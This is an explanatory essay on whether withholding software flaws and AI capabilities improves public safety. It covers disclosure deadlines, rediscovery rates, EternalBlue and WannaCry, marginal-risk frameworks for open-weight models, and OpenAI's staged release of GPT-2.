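# Does withholding information about AI capabilities and security flaws make the public safer?

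## When withholding information can help

In computer security and artificial intelligence (AI), withholding means keeping a software flaw, an AI model or a research result from the public because publication could help attackers. Software makers, AI companies, independent researchers and governments do it. They usually share the information with a chosen group, such as the maintainers of the affected software, while everyone else waits.

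People disagree about withholding information on security flaws because the same details help both defenders and attackers. Suppose a researcher finds that a popular web server mishandles one kind of request and lets a stranger run commands on the machine. The maintainers could use a description of the error to find the lines they need to rewrite, but a criminal could use it to work out which request to send. If the researcher publishes the description, both can start immediately. Telling only the maintainers lets them start work before any criminal knows about the error, as long as nobody else finds it.

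### Flaws, models and research

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or in an AI system that someone can use to make it do harm. An exploit is a working method or program that attacks through the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only the users who install it. Until a patch exists, security researchers call the flaw a zero-day. In full disclosure, whoever finds the flaw publishes the details at once, even if there is no patch. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes after a patch appears or a deadline passes. When several organizations have to prepare repairs together, they may agree on an embargo, under which everyone who knows of the flaw stays silent until a set date. The need for secrecy fades as users install the patch, because the details become less useful to attackers.

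An AI laboratory can also withhold a capability by restricting access to the model itself. It may give the model only to approved users (gated access) or publish it in steps, usually smaller versions first, while watching for harm (staged release). An open-weight model, by contrast, has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. No patch ends the danger from a capable model. Withholding can at best give defenders a period in which they have the model and attackers do not, and defenders must use that time to make repairs.

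Research is harder to contain than either, because other groups working on the same problem may independently discover the same training method or technique for defeating a model's safeguards.

In all of these cases, a laboratory that withholds information can still publish it later, but it cannot take back what it has already published. That is a reason to wait when the danger is unclear, although waiting harms people who could have protected themselves had they known.

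### Locks and ciphers

The best-known arguments against secrecy are older than computers. The American locksmith A. C. Hobbs became famous in England for picking Bramah and Chubb locks that their owners had thought secure. In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), Hobbs and George Dodd defended open discussion of such weaknesses. They argued that "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and already know more than any book could teach them, while honest owners suffer because they lack this knowledge. They compared this to the exposure of adulterated milk in London, which taught customers about tricks that milkmen already knew.

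Some in the trade disagreed. George Price complained in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", given the right tools and dexterity. Yet Price also reported that the Encyclopaedia Britannica had explained the method nearly twenty years before, and that very few people had noticed, which he thought fortunate for the security of the nation's strong boxes. So the two sides disagreed about a question of fact, how many burglars already knew the method. Price's account also suggests that published information can go unused for years.

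Thirty years later, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second is that a system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By secrecy he meant keeping the tables, code books and devices secret. He explicitly excluded the key, which correspondents should be able to change at will. He reasoned that an army has to give its cipher system to many people, and any skirmish might deliver a copy to the enemy.

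Kerckhoffs was writing about design. An engineer can choose in advance what a system's security will depend on, and should choose something small and easy to replace, such as a key. An unpatched flaw is not chosen, and the system's owner can't replace it overnight. One can therefore accept his argument and still think it unwise to announce a flaw on the day it is discovered. Hobbs's case is closer to this situation, but no patch was coming for a lock already bolted to a door, so silence would have protected its owner only until a burglar found the flaw.

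### Counting the days

Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, compares the computer experts' proverb "there is no security through obscurity" with the soldiers' proverb "loose lips sink ships." Simple arithmetic shows how each can be right in different circumstances.

Let D_p be the number of days until users have protection if the finder publishes at once, and D_w the number of days if the finder withholds. D_w may well be larger, because fewer people work on the repair and no public pressure hurries them. Let A be the number of days until attackers obtain the withheld details, whether they find the flaw themselves, steal the information or profit from a leak. Publication gives attackers the details on day zero, so users face D_p days of exposure. Under withholding, exposure starts on day A and ends on day D_w. It therefore lasts max(0, D_w − A) days, the zero covering the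 case in which protection arrives first. Withholding is the safer choice when D_w − A is smaller than D_p, or

A > D_w − D_p.

Secrecy helps only if it delays attackers longer than it delays protection. The period when attackers can act but protection is not yet in place is commonly called the window of exposure, a name the security writer Bruce Schneier gave it in the September 2000 issue of his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*.

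If users could be safe from a flaw within 30 days of its publication or within 90 days under secrecy, the break-even point is day 60.

| Attackers learn the details on day | Protection under secrecy on day | Exposure if published | Exposure if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90 | 30 days | 20 days |
| 60 | 90 | 30 days | 30 days |
| 10 | 90 | 30 days | 80 days |
| 10 | 35 | 30 days | 25 days |

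If attackers find the flaw on day 70, secrecy shortens the public's exposure by ten days. If a rival finds it on day 10, secrecy lengthens exposure by fifty days. In the last row, the rival still finds the flaw early, but the repair is faster and secrecy again shortens exposure. Secrecy can therefore help even when others are close to finding the flaw, provided the maintainer repairs it quickly.

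Nobody knows in advance when someone else will independently find the same flaw, so the decision depends on how likely rediscovery is. The estimates here assume that the chance is the same every day. If 10% of flaws are rediscovered within a year, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is 1 − 0.9^(90/365), or about 3%. If the median time to rediscovery is 30 days, the chance is 1 − 0.5^3, or about 88%. On average, 90 days of secrecy lead to about one day of exposure in the first case and about 52 in the second, while publication leads to 30 in either case. The two policies produce equal exposure when the median time to rediscovery is roughly 71 days. These figures overstate the danger of secrecy by counting every rediscoverer as an attacker, and understate it by ignoring leaks. Even so, they show how a secrecy policy that was sensible when flaws were hard to find can become harmful as flaws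 get easier to find.

### What the count leaves out

A security flaw known to one spy agency poses a different danger each day from one known to every petty criminal with an internet connection. Crypto-Gram (2001) describes danger as a curve over time, with total exposure as the area under it. The curve falls after a patch appears, but never to zero, because some users never install it. Twenty days at a high level of danger can be worse than eighty at a low one, and publication tends to raise the level by bringing in attackers who could not have found the flaw themselves.

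Releasing a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for delayed disclosure to succeed: attackers do not yet know the flaw, the maintainer patches it before others rediscover it, and turning the patch into an exploit takes long enough for users to update. The paper reports that this last step now takes hours rather than days or weeks, while flaws in the software sector take about 63 days on average to remediate. On those figures, attackers have roughly two months to exploit what the patch reveals, even if the flaw stayed secret until the patch was released.

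Repairs also compete for the same people. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (June 2026) treats a company's computers as a network with a limited repair queue. It concludes that finding flaws faster is not enough as a defense, because a backlog increases exposure and gives an intruder more chances to move from one system to the next. In the terms used above, each additional flaw can push back D_p and D_w for all the others.

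When a model is withheld, attackers and defenders may both find substitutes, but at different speeds. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models each group's waiting time separately. Restriction gives well-resourced attackers an advantage in access exactly when they obtain substitutes faster than defenders do. It may still be the better policy, because it also keeps the model from opportunists who would never obtain a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to put a model to protective use, and attackers need three months to get an equivalent. A one-year head start gives defenders about an 11% chance of finishing first. Extending it forever would barely raise that chance, to one in nine, so the length of a head start is poor evidence of its value.

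Landolt and colleagues reach a more hopeful result by modeling a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. Releasing a new model to both sides leaves the defender no better off, because attackers need fewer steps to do damage than defenders need to test a repair, ship it and get it installed. Withholding the model from both gives the defender no advantage either. Giving it to the defender first lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26 per round in their calibration. These figures are tentative, because five simulated experts, all running on the language model GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates. The game also assumes that the attacker cannot obtain the new model or its equal until the head start ends. The exposure formula does not make this assumption, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that it is fragile. According to *Restricting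 the Model, Missing the System* (2026), the institute reported on April 30, 2026 that a second developer's model had scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for the withheld Claude Mythos Preview.

### Marginal risk

If attackers already have something as good, releasing one more copy adds little risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method for estimating marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology or closed models. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk and defenses that exist without the release, shows what the release adds, considers how easily defenses could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions.

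Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk of open models low. They knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. They also assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that the balance between them would not shift dramatically as models improved. They were assessing the models of February 2024. Frontier models now exploit known flaws in real software on their own, so the assumption about the balance needs fresh evidence. Kapoor and colleagues also said that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

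The answer depends heavily on the baseline against which risk is measured. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in their safety frameworks to their models' risk relative to competitors' models. A company might then relax its precautions because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge a rival's model and safeguards well enough, and they warn of a "boiling frog" effect in which small increases in risk accumulate unnoticed. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the same criticism of measuring new models against the most dangerous ones already available, and recommends that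 developers state which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers still have no common baseline.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give the fullest account of when withholding research helps, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. In their account, the answer depends on whether publishing the research would help people misuse it more than it would help others prevent the misuse.

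For attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what they call counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. They refuse to count the chance that another group of researchers will soon publish the same result. Instead, they say, researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This matters for marginal risk because if every group publishes on the grounds that another group soon will, the field will publish everything.

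Attackers must also be able to absorb and apply what they read. This depends largely on whether they follow and understand the research, whether the publication contains all they need or only a fragment, and whether knowledge meant for defense is easily used for attack, as when a detector's design shows how to evade it. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published. A deep scientific insight helps even very skilled groups, while ready-made exploit code also helps people with hardly any skill. Trained model weights matter most to those who could not afford the training.

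Defenders face the same questions of possession and absorption, and a warning is worth little to people who already know of the danger. Three further factors apply to them:

- How many additional people or organizations will work on a solution once the research is public?
- Does an effective solution exist? A superficial change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may lie in the fundamentals of the system. Detection may be enough to stop or deter an attack, or the attack may overwhelm any defense.
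- How hard is it to spread the solution? The owner of a website can change its code centrally. Other remedies need action from millions of people, who may find them costly.

The larger the potential harm, the more the choice between publishing and withholding matters. Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to compare several forms of release, since publishing the idea, the code or the trained model will help different people.

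There is a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least after the maintainer has had time to prepare. Maintainers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the problem completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw unaided. The case is weaker in fields where publication helps defenders less. When a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system in each building. Some viruses still have no vaccine despite repeated attempts to make one. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against a nuclear attack.

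### Why the software lesson may not carry over to AI

When AI researchers argued over programs that generate text, both sides borrowed the language of software disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe objected at the time that much AI misuse exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. In one fraud, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognize one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Telling the public to distrust what it reads has a similar drawback, because people may come to distrust true information as well.

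The usual reply was that misuse could be detected, but they found two difficulties with this. Developers can train a system to evade a detector, so giving everyone the detector may help attackers. A detector that works in a laboratory may also be impractical elsewhere. Catching a caller who impersonates an executive, for example, might require monitoring private calls, with a great deal of computing and many false alarms. They added that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies, which are the most likely to make the discovery without a publication. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only deliberate misuse and set aside the wider benefits of open science, so even a clear loss of security would not by itself justify withholding research.

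The argument depends on what the attacker exploits, and this has changed since 2020. An AI model that finds software flaws threatens software that maintainers can patch, which by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria brings the case closer to ordinary software disclosure. The cases still differ because a published model gives maintainers and attackers alike a tool for finding more flaws, while a published flaw gives a maintainer one identified error to fix. Maintainers still have to run the model, sort the results, write the patches and persuade users to install them.

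## Software flaws before AI: deadlines and what they achieved

Until the early 1990s, people who found a flaw in a widely used program usually told its maker or a small circle of administrators, then waited for a fix. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which Carnegie Mellon University set up after the Morris worm spread through the early internet in 1988, passed reports to software makers and generally published an advisory once a fix existed, but makers had no obligation to produce one. The small circles were also bad at keeping secrets. In *Underground* (1997), Suelette Dreyfus describes how young Australian hackers hunted for and obtained copies of Zardoz, a mailing list on which vetted administrators discussed unpatched flaws.

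Impatience with slow vendors led to Bugtraq, a public mailing list founded in 1993, where anyone could post the full details of a flaw. A less moderated list, Full Disclosure, followed in 2002. Vendors hated the practice. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response center, blamed published exploit code for worms such as Code Red in his essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). He argued that administrators don't need to know how a flaw works to protect themselves, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. That is a fair point once a patch exists, but the people posting to Bugtraq were often complaining that there was no patch.

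Deadlines were the compromise. Starting in October 2000, CERT/CC published flaws 45 days after they were first reported, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It made exceptions for flaws that were already under attack or unusually hard to repair. In July 2014, Google announced Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, and gave every vendor a 90-day deadline.

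The team enforced the rule against the largest vendors. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that the decision looked like a "gotcha" that could hurt its customers. The next month, Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch about to ship, but kept the 90-day deadline.

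Project Zero's 2021 rule, known as 90+30, separates the time for writing a patch from the time for installing it. If the vendor releases a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details. A patch on day 20 therefore leads to publication on day 50. If the vendor has no patch by day 90 and no grace period, Project Zero publishes the details immediately. For flaws that attackers are already using, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

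### From a report to a protected user

A report normally includes a description of the flaw and a small program that triggers it. The vendor's staff reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and queue it. An engineer then finds the underlying mistake, looks for the same mistake elsewhere and writes a fix. Testers run the fix on every supported version, and they need to be careful because patches can introduce new bugs. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) cites an estimate that more than 10% of security patches contain bugs of their own.

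Installation takes further time. Some users get the software through another company, such as a phone manufacturer, which must first build the patch into its own version. Businesses often test a patch before installing it, and home users put off restarting their computers. According to a survey that Bilge and Dumitras cite, a typical Windows user of the time had to deal with 14 separate update mechanisms.

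A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the vendor alone, and only until the patch comes out. It is needed because the vendor pays for the engineers and the testing, while its customers bear most of the losses from an attack. As long as the flaw stays secret, customers can't tell that the vendor is slow. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modeled these incentives in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a vendor left to itself patches later than would be best for society, and a deadline can make it patch sooner. A very short deadline may lead to a hasty patch or to publication of the flaw before a patch exists.

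The threat to publish works only if vendors believe it. If a finder grants an extension whenever a vendor says a fix is difficult, every vendor has a reason to say so. This may explain why Project Zero refused to wait two more days.

### Whether publicity speeds repair

By the previous section's arithmetic, secrecy is worthwhile if it delays attackers longer than it delays protection. The best-known estimate of the delay in protection comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Telang and Yubao Yang. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the flaws became public. Disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. Open-source projects patched faster than makers of closed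 software, and vendors patched severe flaws sooner.

If the daily chance of a patch were constant, that effect would cut an average wait of 100 days to about 40. Keeping a flaw secret without a deadline would then delay the patch by 60 days, so on average it would reduce exposure only if attackers needed more than 60 days to learn of the flaw. This example ignores the time users take to install a patch. It also assumes that published and unpublished flaws were otherwise alike, but people did not choose at random which flaws to publish. They may have been more likely to post a flaw on Bugtraq if it looked easy to fix or if the software's maker had a bad reputation.

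Project Zero's own figures show how vendors respond to the threat of publication, which is closer to what a deadline provides. In *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022), Ryan Schoen wrote that vendors had fixed 351 (93%) of the 376 flaws the team reported under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. In 2021, 14% of flaws needed the grace period after the deadline, and only one exceeded it. From 2019 to 2021, Linux developers took 25 days on average, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83.

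These figures show that large vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline. They don't show how much of the improvement the deadline caused, because Project Zero had no comparison group of similar flaws reported without one. Vendors were also automating their testing and updates in those years, and a report from a famous Google team with a working demonstration probably gets more attention than one from a stranger. Still, the improvement is consistent with what Arora and colleagues found by a different method, and the threat of disclosure seems unlikely to have made vendors slower.

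### What publication does to attacks

Culp's complaint was about attackers, and the figures on attacks are dramatic. Bilge and Dumitras, then at the security company Symantec, had records of the program files downloaded on 11 million Windows computers. They took malicious files that anti-virus products could by then detect, worked out which flaw each one exploited, and searched the old download records for the same files. If a file had appeared before its flaw became public, it was evidence of a zero-day attack that nobody could have recognized at the time.

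They found 18 such flaws, and nobody had previously reported zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. Fifteen of the flaws had each been used against fewer than a thousand of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

That last figure does not measure the harm done by publishing, because Bilge and Dumitras compared downloads before disclosure with anti-virus detections afterwards, which are different measures. They also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. Their method missed most of the zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had already identified in the same years, partly because attackers often hid exploits in documents, which the download records did not cover. The broad pattern is still believable: a few careful attackers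 use a secret flaw against chosen targets, and many more attackers use it once it is public.

Secrecy protected nobody from the attackers who already knew about these 18 flaws, and users had almost no defense for ten months on average. Some attackers stepped up their attacks when they expected a flaw to be disclosed. In 2011, in the two weeks before disclosure of the flaw used against the security company RSA, attackers sent the same exploit file to 15 organizations.

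In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws disclosed to everyone at once with flaws that finders had first reported through limited channels. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Under full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same.

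Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner, when fewer defenses were in place, but they also ended sooner. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra infer that full disclosure made firms put up defenses earlier and that attackers then moved on to other flaws, so they don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their inference is plausible, but the data can't show which policy led to more damage, because alerts record attempts rather than break-ins. Ransbotham and Mitra also warn that weaker or poorer groups may bear more of the harm. A small business that updates once a month is exposed to the early attacks but can make little use of the early warning that helps a firm with staff on duty.

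### How often two people find the same flaw

This leaves open how long a flaw stays secret. The two estimates usually taken as starting points, both from 2017, differ widely.

Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits and the flaws behind them for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The exploits came from a private group that RAND code-named BUSBY and treated as a stand-in for a government's arsenal. In a year, 5.7% of the group's secret flaws became public through someone else. On average, a flaw stayed out of public knowledge for 6.9 years.

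In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%.

| | Ablon | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207, held by one private group | 2,679, reported to software makers |
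| Period | 2002–2016 | 2009–2017 |
| What counts as rediscovery | A secret flaw becomes public through others | A second party reports the same flaw |
| Rate within about 90 days | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rate within a year | 5.7% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |
| Longest period | 40% over 14 years | No figure, since counting stops at the patch |

The gap exists mainly because the flaws were of different kinds. BUSBY's researchers chose flaws that would make reliable exploits and had strong reason to prefer ones that others would overlook. The Chrome and Android reports came from many people searching the same code, often for a reward and sometimes with the same tools. Two people are more likely to find the same flaw when it is easy to find. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programs, gave Herr and colleagues figures that fit this explanation: 16.9% of its most severe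 flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next category down.

The two groups also counted differently. Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only until a patch came out, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public. They also missed flaws found by criminals, who don't report them. Both problems lower their figure. They counted duplicates in which Google itself was one of the two finders, which raises it. They defend that choice by arguing that attackers can run the same tools.

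RAND's 90-day figure also looks low against Ablon's survival analysis, in which a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years, much faster than 5.7% a year would suggest. The rediscovery rates are medians over many intervals, and BUSBY kept adding new flaws during each interval, so some had been secret for only a few days when the counting stopped. That probably explains part of the difference. Herr and colleagues also object to the 90-day figure. They point out that only about 127 of the 207 flaws had accurate dates and that outsiders cannot check the data.

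The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper, from July 2017, reported higher rediscovery rates and suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. But many of the Chrome "duplicates" turned out to be the same flaw reported twice by Google's automated testing system or by one person. The October revision removed them, along with the calculation about the government.

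Neither estimate measures the chance that an enemy has the same flaw, which is what a decision-maker most wants to know. Ablon says that the ideal study would compare several private collections, but their owners don't volunteer them. The uncertainty may be tolerable for a 90-day deadline, because even at the Android rate, four flaws in five are not reported again within three months. It matters a great deal over several years, because at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else makes a flaw public within five years is about 25%.

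### Whether finding flaws pays at all

If rediscovery is rare, one can ask why well-meaning people should look for flaws in the first place. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, raised that doubt. In simplified form, let p be the chance that attackers would ever find a particular flaw on their own, S the damage they would do while it was secret, and F the damage that follows once it is public and many users are still unpatched. Finding and publishing the flaw costs F. Leaving it alone costs p(S + F) on average. Publication therefore reduces the damage only if

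S/F > (1 − p)/p.

With p at 12.7%, the secret attacks would have to do about seven times as much damage as the public ones. With p at 40%, RAND's figure for 14 years, they would have to do only one and a half times as much. Bilge and Dumitras found far more attacks after disclosure than before it, so a simple count favors Rescorla. That count may be misleading, because secret attackers often choose victims who have a lot to lose.

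Rescorla knew that each repair might also leave attackers fewer flaws to find. But from the records he examined, he could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years. If a program has so many flaws that repairs hardly reduce the number, each repair adds another F without making the software much safer.

Andy Ozment replied the same year. According to Herr and colleagues, he searched Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for flaws credited to more than one finder and calculated a rediscovery rate of just under 8%. At that rate, secret attacks would still have to be more than eleven times as damaging for Rescorla's argument to fail. But the rate counts only rediscoveries in the short time before each patch, so the chance over a flaw's whole life must be higher.

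*Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment's later study of the operating system OpenBSD with Stuart Schechter, gives the stronger answer. The two researchers found that reports of flaws in the oldest code became rarer over the years, as one would expect if repairs were leaving fewer flaws to find. The process was slow, since half of the known flaws in that code had taken more than two and a half years to be found. OpenBSD's developers put unusual emphasis on security, so the result may not hold for a product that adds new code faster than anyone can check it.

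Rescorla's question also assumes that attackers find flaws at the same rate whether or not defenders look for them. That may be true, and attackers won't stop looking just because defenders do. His argument is most persuasive for obscure flaws in old software that few people attack, and least persuasive for flaws in software that every office uses.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a flaw of the latter kind. Its exploit, EternalBlue, used a mistake in how Windows shared files over a network to let an intruder run commands on another machine without anyone clicking on anything. Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in the *Washington Post* in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. Former officials told them that the intelligence it produced was extraordinary, and that people inside the agency had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous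 to keep from Microsoft.

The US government has a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh a flaw's usefulness for spying against the danger to everyone who runs the software. In this case the secret got out through theft rather than rediscovery. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. The agency warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14. On May 12, WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

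Secret exploits can leak through use as well as theft, because each attack gives the target a chance to learn them. A rediscovery rate does not account for either risk. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group it called Buckeye had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after watching an NSA attack. One of the flaws Buckeye exploited was closely related to the one EternalBlue used, and Microsoft fixed both in its March 2017 update.

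Microsoft learned of the flaw in time to release a patch a month before the exploit became public. WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch, and enough machines were still unprotected for it to disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in the English National Health Service. The UK's National Audit Office found that the health service's digital agency had told trusts in March and again in April to install the patch. Most of the infected machines there ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Windows XP users had a better reason for being unprotected, since Microsoft gave them a free patch only after the attack had begun.

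The March update protected anyone who had installed it from this route of attack, so the NSA's secrecy did not by itself cause the infections of May 2017. But the secrecy mattered because it left users less time to install the patch. If the agency had told Microsoft in 2012, users could have installed it over several years, while no finished exploit was public. Instead, they had one month before the exploit was published and two before the WannaCry worm. Six weeks after WannaCry, the NotPetya attack used EternalBlue again, together with stolen passwords that let it reach even patched machines.

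One could still defend the original decision if five years of intelligence prevented something worse than the public damage. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because the benefits are secret. But an agency that keeps such a flaw needs to plan for losing control of it, and the plan has to allow for months of patching after the vendor is warned.

### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial policy of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor received the report, which product is affected, when it filed the report and when the 90-day deadline expires. It still keeps the technical details private. The policy was meant mainly to help companies that build other people's code into their own products, and that often pass on a patch long after its author has released it. If they know a patch is coming, they can have people ready to pass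 it on sooner.

Attackers also learn from the announcement which product to search. Project Zero judged this a small risk, because knowing the name of a large product does little to help someone find one flaw in it. That seems right for Windows or Android. For a program of a few thousand lines, the name alone might save an attacker a lot of searching. The easier it becomes to search a whole program, the less its size protects it.

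Most of the evidence in this section has the same weakness: it reflects how people found and exploited flaws before AI. The rediscovery rates come from years when skilled people did the searching, helped by programs that fed software random input until it crashed. Herr and colleagues noted even then that when a tool is widely used, two parties are more likely to find the same flaw. Project Zero's 30 days for installing a patch are likewise based on the assumption that attackers need some time to work backwards from the patch to an exploit. Several critics had these assumptions in mind when they argued in 2026 that the 90-day deadline is obsolete.

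The findings about vendors and users depend less on how fast anyone discovers flaws. A company that ignores a private report has the same reasons to do so whether a person or a program wrote it, and hospitals will not restart their computers to patch a flaw any sooner because it was easy to find. But a deadline can only hurry a vendor that has engineers to spare. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure increased attacks more when people were reporting many flaws at once, and suggested that attackers may choose the weeks when defenders are busiest.

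## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because of possible misuse. No leading laboratory had done this with a language model before. OpenAI hoped mainly to gain time, and called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a phrase from software security. But GPT-2 had no vendor to notify, and its ability to write convincing prose could not be patched like a software flaw.

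GPT-2 can continue any passage a user gives it by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. About half of its samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

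OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam, phishing and abusive or fake social media posts. OpenAI therefore withheld the largest model, the training data and the training code. It published a paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it. It admitted some researchers could reproduce the work, but expected its decision to limit how many did so at first.

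### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a plan to publish increasingly large versions, and on November 5 it released the full model, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported that day.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
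| February | 124 million | 8% | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on misuse, model contract for partners |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | Detector for GPT-2's text |

Staged release relies on smaller models writing less coherently, which makes them less useful to spammers. The developer then considers how people use one size when deciding whether to release the next. In May, OpenAI said it had considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others might publish a similar model, what misuse had appeared, and how much demand there was for legitimate uses. OpenAI set no threshold that would have stopped the next release.

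Four academic partners received early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could use the model. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text, and the University of Oregon worked on bias. Under the standard contract, partners reported to OpenAI every four weeks and submitted papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. They needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds.

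This gave OpenAI some control over the evidence others would use to judge its decisions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not have to fear losing access after an unflattering result.

### Misuse, detection and belief

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the results. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few explicit plans, but no malicious code and no large-scale misuse. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman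 and colleagues thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted it, which suggests that announcing a dangerous model can itself attract people who want to misuse it. Monitoring forums could not show them what well-funded groups such as state agencies were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

OpenAI's best detector recognized text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half the samples were human-written. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Suppose that one post in a hundred on a website comes from GPT-2 and the detector misjudges 5% of posts of either kind. Among 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

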